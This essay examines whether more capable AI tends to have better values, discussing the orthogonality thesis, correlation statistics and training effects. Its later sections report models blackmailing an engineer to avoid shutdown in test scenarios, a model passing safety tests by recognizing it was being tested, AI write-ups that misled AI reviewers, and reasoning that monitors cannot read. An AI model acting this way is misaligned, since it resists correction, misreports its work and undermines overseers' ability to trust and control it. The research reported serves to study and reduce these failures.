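# Whether more capable AI tends to have better values: correlation without denying the orthogonality thesis

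## What the orthogonality thesis claims and what it leaves open

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any ultimate goal. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have making paperclips as its only ultimate goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, and it has since been a premise in many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and it leaves open whether the AI systems people actually build tend to have better values as they become more capable.

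Intelligence has a narrow meaning in this debate, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Capability is a fair synonym. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a further goal, as a person might save money to buy a house. Misalignment is a significant difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) instead calls goals misaligned when they conflict with human interests.

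The orthogonality thesis matters because it implies that developers can't count on good values to come with greater intelligence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the thesis this way when laying out the case that AI agents may seek power: success in training a highly capable planner "doesn't guarantee" that the planner will care about human welfare, be averse to power or have any other given final goal. This claim rules out only a guarantee, so capability and good values could still be correlated.

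### Bostrom's thesis and its caveats

Bostrom states the thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Each point on a graph with these axes stands for an agent that could exist. His examples of final goals are deliberately odd, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating decimals of pi forever. The idea is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. Philosophers call claims about possibility modal claims, so the thesis in this form can be called modal orthogonality.

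Bostrom attached several caveats to the thesis. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex motivations, because these take memory. To count as having a set of goals, an agent may need to integrate them with its decision-making, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. Some combinations of intelligence and goals will not last in minds that can modify themselves. For example, a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon stop being clever. He called these constraints weak. Cannon (2012) replied within weeks, in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, that at least two of them look strong.

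The memory constraint matters most at low levels of intelligence. If complex goals need a capable mind, then very unintelligent agents cannot hold rich and humane values, and a survey of the remaining possible agents might well find that goals grow more complex as intelligence rises. But this only sets a minimum level of intelligence for having complex values. It does not prevent a highly intelligent agent from having a very simple goal, which is the combination that worries people.

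In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom wrote that the thesis implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but not that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence. The thesis therefore leaves open how hard each combination is to build, which must have a large influence on which agents people end up building.

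Bostrom based his case partly on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn everything there is to know about what is good without coming to want it. Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if beliefs can sometimes motivate, because a strong enough standing desire could override them, or high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. He also allowed that a powerful optimizing system could be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires.

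The orthogonality thesis is also plausible partly because it defines intelligence narrowly. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any suffering that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom answers that the man could still be an excellent planner, which is all that "intelligence" means here. So a philosopher who believes that any fully rational agent would be moral can accept modal orthogonality without contradiction, provided that an agent can be skilled at planning without being fully rational. How often this happens in trained systems is an empirical question.

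### Three routes to predicting an agent's goals

Bostrom argued in the same paper that we can still predict something about what an advanced AI would want, even though goals can vary freely among possible agents, and he described three ways to do so.

An observer can sometimes predict an AI's final goals from how it came into being, whether by design or by inheritance. If the programmers know how to give a system a stable goal, an observer who knows who they are and what they want can predict what the system will pursue. A digital copy of a particular human brain might inherit that person's motives and keep them, perhaps even after later enhancement made it superintelligent, although Bostrom warned that copying and enhancement could corrupt them.

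In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that large language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn statistical patterns from text that humans wrote. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply to them". The argument gives a reason to expect capability and human-like values to arrive together in one kind of system, but it does not refute modal orthogonality, since a fact about how today's models learn does not show that other agents are impossible. Heylighen also argues against that possibility directly, claiming that an intelligence without values could not tell what is relevant and would be overwhelmed by the number of options to consider. Even if this is right, a paperclip maker needs only a sense of what is relevant to paperclips, and it is hard to see why that would have to include concern for people.

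Bostrom's remaining way to predict an agent's behavior is through convergent instrumental reasons. Under instrumental convergence, certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own reasoning, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources. An agent that wants only to calculate pi would have a use for all five. More computers, for example, would let it calculate more decimals. In many situations it would also have a reason to remove threats to itself, which might include humans.

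Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis already predicts a relation between intelligence and behaviour. He writes that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize instrumental reasons for action, so, other things equal, they should act on them more. The relation he expected is mostly unwelcome, and it holds between intelligence and instrumental goals, while final goals can still vary. It also makes good behaviour ambiguous evidence of an agent's final goals. An agent whose final goal is to calculate pi might cooperate with humans for as long as that helps it calculate more decimals, and turn on them once it no longer does.

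### Armstrong's two versions

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He concedes that the original thesis is false if "taken literally", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of becoming much less efficient, and others are so complicated that writing them down would take several planets' worth of material. He excludes both kinds. He also drops the claim that goals and intelligence "freely vary" in any dynamic sense, and argues only that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

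Armstrong's main argument is about what denying the thesis would imply. If no efficient agent with some goal G can exist, then a designer with unlimited time and intelligence who tried to build an AI to pursue G would have to fail. A human society with a million years and a strong motive to build one would fail too, and no pattern of training or evolution could ever produce such an agent by accident. Armstrong rightly finds these consequences extraordinary. In a second argument, he imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions about what would happen if someone acted in a given way. If an ordinary human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle which action would best serve G, the two together would form a superintelligence with goal G. To reject this, a critic would have to hold that general skill at prediction stops working when an AI with certain goals uses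 it.

Armstrong thought his arguments fell short of proof for agents that humans could actually build, so he moved to what he called a still weaker thesis, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". He probably meant that few combinations of high intelligence and final goals are impossible. But the sentence can also naturally be read as a claim about likelihood. Knowing that someone is a nurse does not settle how they vote, but it does constrain a sensible guess. If high intelligence provides extremely little constraint in that sense, then learning that an agent is intelligent should barely change anyone's estimate of its goals, which is a far stronger claim than the thesis it replaced.

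Armstrong moves between the two readings. He opens with famous scientists who ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton) and murderous (Ted Kaczynski), and takes them as a hint that intelligence has no strong effect on ethics. A few chosen examples are enough to refute the idea that intelligence guarantees decency, but finding out whether decency is more, less or equally common among the very intelligent would take a sample and a comparison group.

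Elsewhere he is more careful, writing that the first advanced AIs will come from a specific team with specific methods, and that their training will probably focus on "a narrow target in the space of goals". He treats the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that intelligence alone will not supply good goals. He also considers human goals likely, because they are the easiest for people to understand and so the easiest to try to put into an AI. Bostrom held nearly the opposite view, that a system with a simple goal like counting sand grains would be easier to build than one with human-like values. He and Bostrom, whose two papers established the thesis, agree about which goals are possible but disagree about which are likely.

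### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky separates two forms of the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the technical explainer site Arbital. According to the weak form, some possible agent design optimizes for paperclips, since making paperclips is a tractable goal. This is close to Armstrong's restricted version. The strong form adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. If rich aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. According to strong orthogonality, an agent that simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them as the humans who want the money.

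Strong orthogonality could be false. It would fail if a paperclip maximizer needed a blind spot to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless, and that blind spot made it worse at thinking. It would also fail if some goals were much harder than others for agents to keep while rewriting themselves. Yudkowsky was 99 percent confident in the thesis. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this was far too high. He thought so even for a weaker version, in which a paperclip maximizer need only be half as cognitively efficient as its rivals, though he considered that version very likely. He added that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news. When he imagined a goal that does not combine well with great intelligence, he thought of "human values" much sooner than paperclips.

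Even the strong form of the thesis does not predict which goals AI systems will have. Arbital says explicitly that orthogonality does not settle whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip maker or a kind machine. The thesis supports two modest claims, that people can build a nice AI and that they can also fail, in which case the AI will not become nice on its own. Strong orthogonality does rule out one way capability and values could become linked. If certain goals made agents less effective, agents with those goals would tend to lose out to others, and the survivors' goals would no longer be a random mix. If no goal makes an agent less effective, that link disappears, but developers' aims and the content of training data can still tie values to capability.

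### From "possible" to "likely"

Several critics have complained that people who use the thesis do not keep these claims apart. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, found the thesis true but useless as its supporters defended it, and useful but implausible as they applied it. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, developed this complaint by accusing them of a "motte and bailey" argument, in which a person gets agreement on a modest claim and then proceeds as if a bolder one had been established. The modest claim is that unfriendly AI is theoretically possible. A bolder one is that there is a substantial chance of it. The boldest is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so knowing how intelligent an agent is tells us almost nothing about its goals.

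That last claim, that capability and values are statistically independent, matters because only a small fraction of possible goals is compatible with human survival. If a superintelligence's goals were like a random draw from all possible goals, disaster would be nearly certain. Modal orthogonality does not justify assuming a random draw. One of Cooper's readers, borrowing an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, pointed out that a car could in principle have any goal, but that this has almost no bearing on what real cars do.

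Cooper's evidence for how common the slide is is suggestive but thin. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, though an early comment had probably tipped them off. Cooper estimates that between 20 and 80 percent of effective altruists who know the thesis hold the independence reading, a wide range that reflects how little the polls settle. The published examples vary in strength. One paper on catastrophic risk is a clear case, since it called an AI's goals "essentially arbitrary" and cited Bostrom for the claim. Cooper admits that Tarsney is a doubtful case, because the phrase "no intrinsic relationship" comes just before the explanation that intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal.

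Another exchange under Cooper's post shows how easily this charge can be taken too far. A reader quoted a four-step argument by Yudkowsky that goes from orthogonality, through instrumental convergence and rapid capability gains, to the conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. The reader objected that this shows only that AI will not necessarily be aligned. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky's next sentence introduces further reasons to think the problem is hard. The case that misalignment is likely has to rest on further reasons of this kind. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, for example, base their argument on the training method, claiming that AI trained like today's most capable models could learn goals that conflict with human interests unless people make a substantial effort to prevent it.

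Cooper is also slightly unfair in accusing Armstrong of arguing only against an overly strong rival view, that all superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Armstrong did name a milder rival, that no superintelligence could have goals from certain large categories, and conceded that his arguments are weaker against it. But Cooper's main point still holds, because neither rival view is about correlation. Even if every goal were possible for some superintelligence, most superintelligences could have similar goals, much as most humans do.

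Recent critics tend to grant that a highly intelligent agent could have arbitrary goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay, accepts "logical orthogonality", the claim that a genius paperclip maximizer is possible, but disputes "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary goals would survive realistic training, competition and self-modification. Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", that beliefs and values cannot be cleanly separated, also disputes more than whether such minds are possible.

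Richard Ngo, first author of the deep learning paper, made the same distinction in reply to a commenter who took the thesis to mean that goals and beliefs are uncorrelated. Ngo answered that the thesis was always about which agents are possible, not which are likely. He called the uncorrelated reading very extreme and said it would imply, for example, that superintelligences are just as likely as humans to have goals involving confused concepts such as souls or phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things release. An agent that understands chemistry could conceivably devote itself to phlogiston, but hardly anyone would expect it to.

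The commenter's misreading was easy to make, partly because of Bostrom's word "orthogonality". In geometry, orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, but statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal. Cooper found that the most popular answers in two online statistics discussions explained the word that way. Bostrom's graph suggests the geometrical meaning, in which two axes at right angles show which combinations could occur. Variables plotted on such axes can still be correlated, as people's heights and weights are.

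## What it means for capability and values to be correlated

Capability and values are correlated, in the broad sense of the word, if knowing how capable an agent is helps to predict what it values. The quantity to estimate is P(values | capability, way of making the agent), the probability that an agent has certain values given its capability and the process that produced it. For a given process, capability and values are statistically independent only if this probability is the same at every level of capability.

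The process includes the training data, the training method, the developers' aims and the tests they use to decide which models to release. It belongs in the formula because a different process could produce equally capable agents with very different values. A commenter on the online essay *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* put the question in nearly this form, as the probability of a set of values given "environmental and developmental conditions".

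A correlation also needs a reference population, the set of agents it describes, such as every model released in 2026 or every model from one company. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes showed how much this choice matters in a comment on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. He more or less accepted that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated across all possible intelligent programs one megabyte long. But he thought an AI built by human programmers was much less likely to have a randomly selected goal.

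Cooper points out that motivations have no natural order, so anyone who wants to track how values change with intelligence must first choose a standard for ranking them. People with different standards could disagree about whether capability and good values are positively or negatively correlated in the same models. If models refuse more requests as they become more capable, someone worried about misuse might call that an improvement, while someone who wants AI to follow its users' wishes might not.

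### A correlation with no empty cells

Suppose a population contains 1,000 agents, half of them highly capable. Call an agent benign if it would not seriously harm people in pursuit of its goals.

| | Benign | Not benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Less capable | 300 | 200 | 500 |

Ninety percent of the highly capable agents are benign, compared with 60 percent of the others. Someone who knows nothing about an agent should think it 75 percent likely to be benign, and 90 percent likely after learning that it is highly capable. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, is (450 × 200 − 50 × 300) / √(500 × 500 × 750 × 250), or about 0.35.

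This correlation is compatible with modal orthogonality because every combination of the two traits occurs in the table, including 50 agents that are highly capable but not benign.

An empty cell would not show that a combination is impossible. If one highly capable agent in 10,000 were harmful, a sample of 500 would contain no harmful ones about 95 percent of the time. Even a census of every AI ever built would leave out designs that nobody has tried. Arbital gives an example of a design that does not allow every goal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. A population of only AIXI-tl agents would contain none that wanted to create huge diamonds in the outside world, but an agent with a different design could want that.

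To show that a combination is impossible, a critic needs a reason why no design could have it, and observing many systems that lack it doesn't provide one. Bostrom's caveat about very unintelligent systems rests on such a reason. *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gives the example of a worm with 302 neurons, which cannot want to get a job because it has no concept of one.

### Differences between models and changes within one

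A correlation between capability and values across models may not predict how one model's values will change as it improves, because the two relationships can have opposite signs. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of coffee. Drinking coffee might make everyone more neurotic, yet people who drink a lot of it could still be less neurotic than average, because calm people worry less about their health and so drink more. A pattern across people is certain to hold within each person only under a strict condition called ergodicity, which roughly means that differences between individuals match the changes in each individual over time. AI models might not meet this condition either. More capable models could be more honest than less capable ones even if each model becomes less honest during the last stage of its training.

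Pooling models from several developers can produce a misleading correlation. Suppose lab A has three models with capability scores of 1, 2 and 3 and safety scores of 3, 2 and 1. Lab B's models score 4, 5 and 6 on capability and 6, 5 and 4 on safety. Within each lab, safety falls as capability rises, and the correlation is −1. But across all six models the correlation is about +0.54, because lab B's models average three points higher on both scales, which outweighs the decline within each lab.

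Statisticians call a reversal of this kind Simpson's paradox. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which it appeared in 1.67 percent of randomly generated tables of three yes-or-no variables, and they think it is more common in real research than published reports suggest. It seems it could easily occur in AI, since a few developers make most of the leading models and each has its own methods. Real figures are less tidy than the example. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that correlations between capability and safety within developers were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged near zero.

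Both figures in the two-lab example are correct, but they apply to different questions. A customer who knows how capable each of the six models is, but not who made it, should expect the more capable ones to be safer. If the trend within Lab B continues, its managers should expect their next, more capable model to be less safe than the last.

Neither figure shows that capability has a causal effect on safety, meaning that making a model more capable while changing nothing else about it would change how safe it was. Cooper suggests that there could be such an effect, because it might turn out to be very hard to model social behavior without acquiring some genuine sense of social responsibility. Cooper also gives an example of reasoning changing a person's goals. As a child, Cooper wanted to be both a palaeontologist and an astronaut, but gave up on the combination after realizing that the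 two careers required very different skills. One could object that these were only instrumental goals. Cooper dismisses this objection as a semantic game, but the distinction matters because the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and a better planner would be expected to revise its instrumental ones.

Capability and values can also go together because they have a shared cause. Lab B might have more money than lab A and spend it on both better engineers and a larger safety team. *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* claims more generally that selection pressures shape both an agent's intelligence and its goals. Another possible shared cause is post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text, because it can improve both skills and conduct. Post-training can also affect safety separately from capability. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a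 safety test for coding agents, found marked differences in safety between models of similar competence and attributed them largely to post-training. This inference is reasonable, though comparing finished models cannot prove it.

A correlation that comes from a shared cause is still useful for prediction as long as the cause keeps operating. If lab B's money explains the pooled correlation, a customer can still use capability as a rough guide to safety. But lab A could not make its models safer just by making them more capable, and the correlation could disappear if lab B closed its safety team and kept its engineers. The correlation would be more likely to survive such a change if capability directly improved values.

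### Final goals, dispositions and behavior

Researchers can observe behavior most easily, and a correlation between capability and good behavior need not extend to final goals. Suppose the people who filled in the table of 1,000 agents judged them by how they behaved in tests. Half of the agents in each row care about people for their own sake, and they all behave well. The other half care only about calculating pi. Among the highly capable agents, 200 of the 250 pi calculators realize that developers would shut down a badly behaved system, so they behave well too. Only 50 of the 250 less capable pi calculators realize this. The totals of well-behaved agents are again 450 and 300, so capability again has a correlation of 0.35 with good behavior, but its correlation with final goals is zero.

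A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, whether it comes from a final goal, an instrumental goal or a habit. The 200 capable pi calculators are disposed to behave well while developers can shut them down. For many purposes that is all a user needs. But it would offer little protection if the agents later became able to prevent a shutdown. An ordinary test could not distinguish them from the agents that care about people.

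A model can also behave better than its dispositions would suggest because it is incompetent. *SABER* (2026), another test of coding agents, found that some models avoided harm mainly by failing to find a workable way to do the task. Wang and colleagues warn that AgentHarm, a widely used test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, scores a failed attempt as safe. This makes weak models look safer than they are, so it could hide a positive correlation between capability and good dispositions, or produce a negative one where none exists. *V³AST-Bench* reduces the problem with "capability-twin" tasks, which test whether a model can do a piece of work at all, separately from how it responds to risk.

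### Attractors and drift

Some arguments for a correlation start from the idea that training, competition or reflection changes agents' values, and that many agents end up with similar ones. In mathematics, an attractor is a state, or set of states, that a changing system approaches over time. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system approaches it. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* entry compares this to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows toward the lowest point. For an AI, the state is its current values, and an attractor is a set of values that agents with many different starting values move toward.

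Under Milnor's 1985 definition, an attractor only has to draw in a set of starting points with positive measure, which means roughly that a randomly chosen starting point has a nonzero chance of ending up there. A system can have several attractors, each with its own basin of starting points, as MathWorld's *Attractor* entry notes. So someone who thinks that benevolence is an attractor has to show that its basin is large and that real AI systems start inside it. A paperclip maximizer that protected its goal from every change would already be at a different attractor. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* proposes the pursuit of greater intelligence as an attractor, distinct from both human morality and paperclips.

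Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found something resembling several separate attractors in today's models. They had copies of the same language model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics, and converted each response into a list of numbers representing its content and style. The conversations started out similar but ended in a different region for each model. Repeating some of the debates with different random seeds led to comparable regions. When two different models debated, each tended to move toward the other's region, though some models shifted their partner more than others. Ko and Geiping call the end regions "attractor-like basins", although a basin usually means the set of starting points that lead to an attractor. Their method measures how models talk, which is only indirect evidence about their values. Still,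 the results illustrate that systems can each settle reliably but in different places.

Convergence toward a point is different from drift in a direction. Suppose one agent scores 0 and another 20 on some scale of caution. If each moves halfway toward 10 every month, their scores after one month are 5 and 15, and the gap keeps shrinking. If instead each gains one point a month, both become more cautious but the gap stays at 20, and nothing stops them from becoming too cautious to be useful. An observer who saw only the first agent's score rise from 0 to 5 could not tell whether the agents were converging or drifting.

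*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different values to follow while they worked on a programming benchmark. When the agents could rewrite those values at every step, the spread in their performance shrank roughly threefold. Agents that began with "openness", which had done best, got worse, and those that began with "conservation", which had done worst, improved. This looks like convergence, but the performance scores only suggest that the values themselves moved closer together.

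In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's behavior, and decide when to stop. Two Claude models stopped in every run, usually after a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only 11 percent of its runs, and when Stroganov extended one of them, it kept elaborating its prompt through 101 rounds. Yet honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts and lasted through many revisions, though the wording kept changing. Whether a system has converged can therefore depend on what an observer measures. Stroganov notes that the experiment measured the prompts' content, not the models' behavior.

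An attractor produces a correlation with capability only if more capable agents get closer to it or are more likely to reach it. If all agents reached it regardless of ability, capability would not predict their values. Values can also converge without any change in the average. Suppose three less capable agents score 0, 5 and 10 for benevolence, and three more capable ones all score 5. The correlation coefficient is zero because both groups average 5, but capability and values are not independent, since anyone who knows that an agent is in the more capable group can predict its score exactly. Cooper uses "convergence" to mean that agents' motivations become more predictable as their intelligence rises.

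### From possible minds to the minds people make

Capability and values could be independent among all possible minds and still be correlated among the minds that people make. Since there are infinitely many possible minds, we need a way to weight them before we can say whether the two traits are independent. A standard approach in theoretical computer science treats shorter programs as more probable, with each extra bit of code halving the probability. Taylor reads strong orthogonality as implying that the code for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a constant. Under this weighting, an agent's probability is roughly the product of a number that depends on its intelligence and a number that depends on its goal, which is what it means for the two to be independent.

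Developers don't draw AI programs at random, however, and selection alone can create a correlation. Suppose they start with 500 capable minds and 500 less capable ones, and half of each group is benign and half harmful, so the two traits are independent. They then delete 80 percent of the capable, harmful minds, because these do the most noticeable damage, and keep the rest. Of the 300 capable minds that remain, 250 are benign, or 83 percent, compared with 50 percent of the less capable ones. The correlation has risen from zero to about 0.33, although no mind changed its values and capability did not make any mind more benign.

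A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* described a similar mechanism, in which people delete AIs that try to do misaligned things, which creates evolutionary pressure toward friendliness. The commenter assumed that AI would advance very slowly and would not be deceptive. The second assumption is crucial, because if capable, harmful minds hid their goals well and developers caught only 20 percent of them, 200 would survive, and only 56 percent of the capable minds would be benign.

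Other kinds of selection can make the correlation negative. Suppose the developers delete only the 250 minds that are neither capable nor benign, since nobody has any use for them. Half of the capable minds are benign, and so are all of the remaining less capable ones, which gives a correlation of −0.5.

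## How training could tie values to capability

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can affect both its skills and its values. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of mostly human text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. RL is taking up a growing share of training, so a correlation between capability and values that comes from pretraining could fade in future models even if it is strong today.

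### Skills and norms from the same text

A model learns human norms from the same text that teaches it skills. It can hardly predict the next line of a quarrel, an apology or a court judgment without picking up what people consider fair. Heylighen's argument that language models absorb values along with knowledge relies on this. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge adds that people love to discuss values, so a model has plenty of material and learns them mostly as a by-product of its training on text. If so, a model that learns more from its text should become both more skilled and better informed about norms.

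But people also write about cruelty, fraud and murderous robots. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces one failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models partly to such material. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Most of their safety training was on ordinary chats, which did not cover situations where a model could use software tools to act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the models therefore fell back on what pretraining had led them to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Two results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Further training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, although the stories were not about blackmail.

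Training on human text seems to give a model a range of characters to play, and later training influences which one appears. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive*, another essay by Millidge, suggested that such models are good at pursuing any goal that a human might plausibly have. That excludes most of Bostrom's strange examples but not greed or revenge, which a model should also portray better as it learns more from text. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could still end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen.

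Experiments have had mixed results on whether such effects last through RL. Kutasov and colleagues trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The benefit of the documents lasted through RL that rewarded harmless behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less durable effect. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in settings similar to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs.

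One possible explanation is that Anthropic's RL rewarded good conduct, whereas training for reasoning mostly rewards correct answers. If so, more RL on mathematics and code would weaken the link between skills and human norms. A system that learned entirely by playing games would not have that link.

### Values that take capability to grasp

Some values are too complex for a weak system to hold, as Bostrom noted about very unintelligent minds. Respecting someone's autonomy, for example, requires telling persuasion from manipulation. This implies a correlation between capability and holding such values. Suppose 100 models are too weak to grasp some value, another 100 can grasp it, and half of the second group hold it. The chance that a model holds the value is 25 percent across all 200 models and 50 percent in the stronger group. Within the stronger group, extra capability need not make any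 difference.

Leading models are probably past this threshold for most everyday human values. Millidge observed in 2024 that language models were already about as good as people at judging whether a situation was ethical. The threshold helps explain why early chatbots could not be considerate, but it gives little reason to expect next year's model to be kinder than this year's.

It is also possible to understand a value without holding it, as successful con artists do. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence both for and against a link between the two. Among experimental models that had studied the constitution documents, those that recalled more of the content also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test, so they had apparently not just memorized it. But RL improved models' recall without improving their open-ended scores. Models also answered differently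 depending on whether a question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and this gap was still present in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

A different training method could produce highly capable systems that never learn about human values, though it would not make complex values easier to grasp. *orthogonality is expensive* points out that a system that learns everything from one reward acquires only the information relevant to that reward. A chess program, for example, can play excellently without the concept of autonomy.

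### Selection by developers and customers

Developers retrain or withhold models that visibly misbehave, and customers stop paying for them. A company can fix this misbehavior while making its next model smarter, so conduct and capability improve together. Anthropic overhauled its safety training after finding the blackmail problem, and Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 showed no misbehavior on the same family of tests.

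The same pressure favors misbehavior that tests don't detect. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas that resembled the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues consider the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

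Sonnet 4.5 also shows how a model can pass a test by recognizing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay about research on models' internal workings, reports that the model's misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with noticing, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

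More capable models may also be harder to inspect in other ways. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose write-ups convinced AI reviewers that the systems had accomplished things they had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewers had instructions to look for exactly this kind of cheating. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or AI monitor to read. If observed misbehavior falls as capability rises, models may be behaving better, or monitors may be catching less of it.

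Scoring could even penalize good values directly. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that a truly aligned model would not always tell graders what they wanted to hear. It might also spend effort wondering whether solving endless calculus problems was the best way to do good. A model with fewer scruples would get higher scores. The calculus example is speculative, but the grader example is easy to believe because people often like agreement more than they should.

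Developers and customers will keep rejecting visibly bad products whatever the training method. Some are stricter than others, and cheating rates already differ widely between developers. RL on long tasks gives models more room to find strategies that nobody anticipated, and it gives people more model output to check. A correlation between capability and visible conduct should therefore survive the shift to RL better than a correlation between capability and final goals.

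### Alignment training in more capable models

Alignment training might also work better on more capable models. Given the same examples of honest answers, a weak model might learn only to avoid certain phrases, while a stronger one might work out the principle of honesty and apply it to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* contains some of the best evidence that training can convey principles in this way.

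Kutasov and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It gave in 22 percent of the time on average. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting similar temptations, which only lowered the rate to 15 percent. They then produced new transcripts by giving the AI extra instructions to be open and respect rules, and removed the instructions before training. The AI resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

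In another dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI itself was not tempted. Training on three million tokens of this advice (a token is a short piece of text, often a word) lowered the rate to about 1 percent, a result that took about 85 million tokens with the temptation transcripts. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit. Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate was 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution combined with fictional stories reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

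These experiments show that alignment training can affect behavior in unfamiliar situations, but not that it does so more reliably in more capable models. Testing that would require giving the same training to models of different ability and comparing the results. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about scale, and that their methods could become less effective as models improve, although they have seen no sign of this yet. One detail even counts against a link between capability and better behavior. They chose Sonnet 4 to write the advice data because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior they were trying to remove.

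Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, come closer to comparing models of different sizes. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten common failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents used to develop them. This suggests that alignment methods can keep working as models grow, but not that they work better on larger ones.

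The same experiment suggests that capability and values could also improve together if more capable AI helps developers align the next generation, at least for failures that benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

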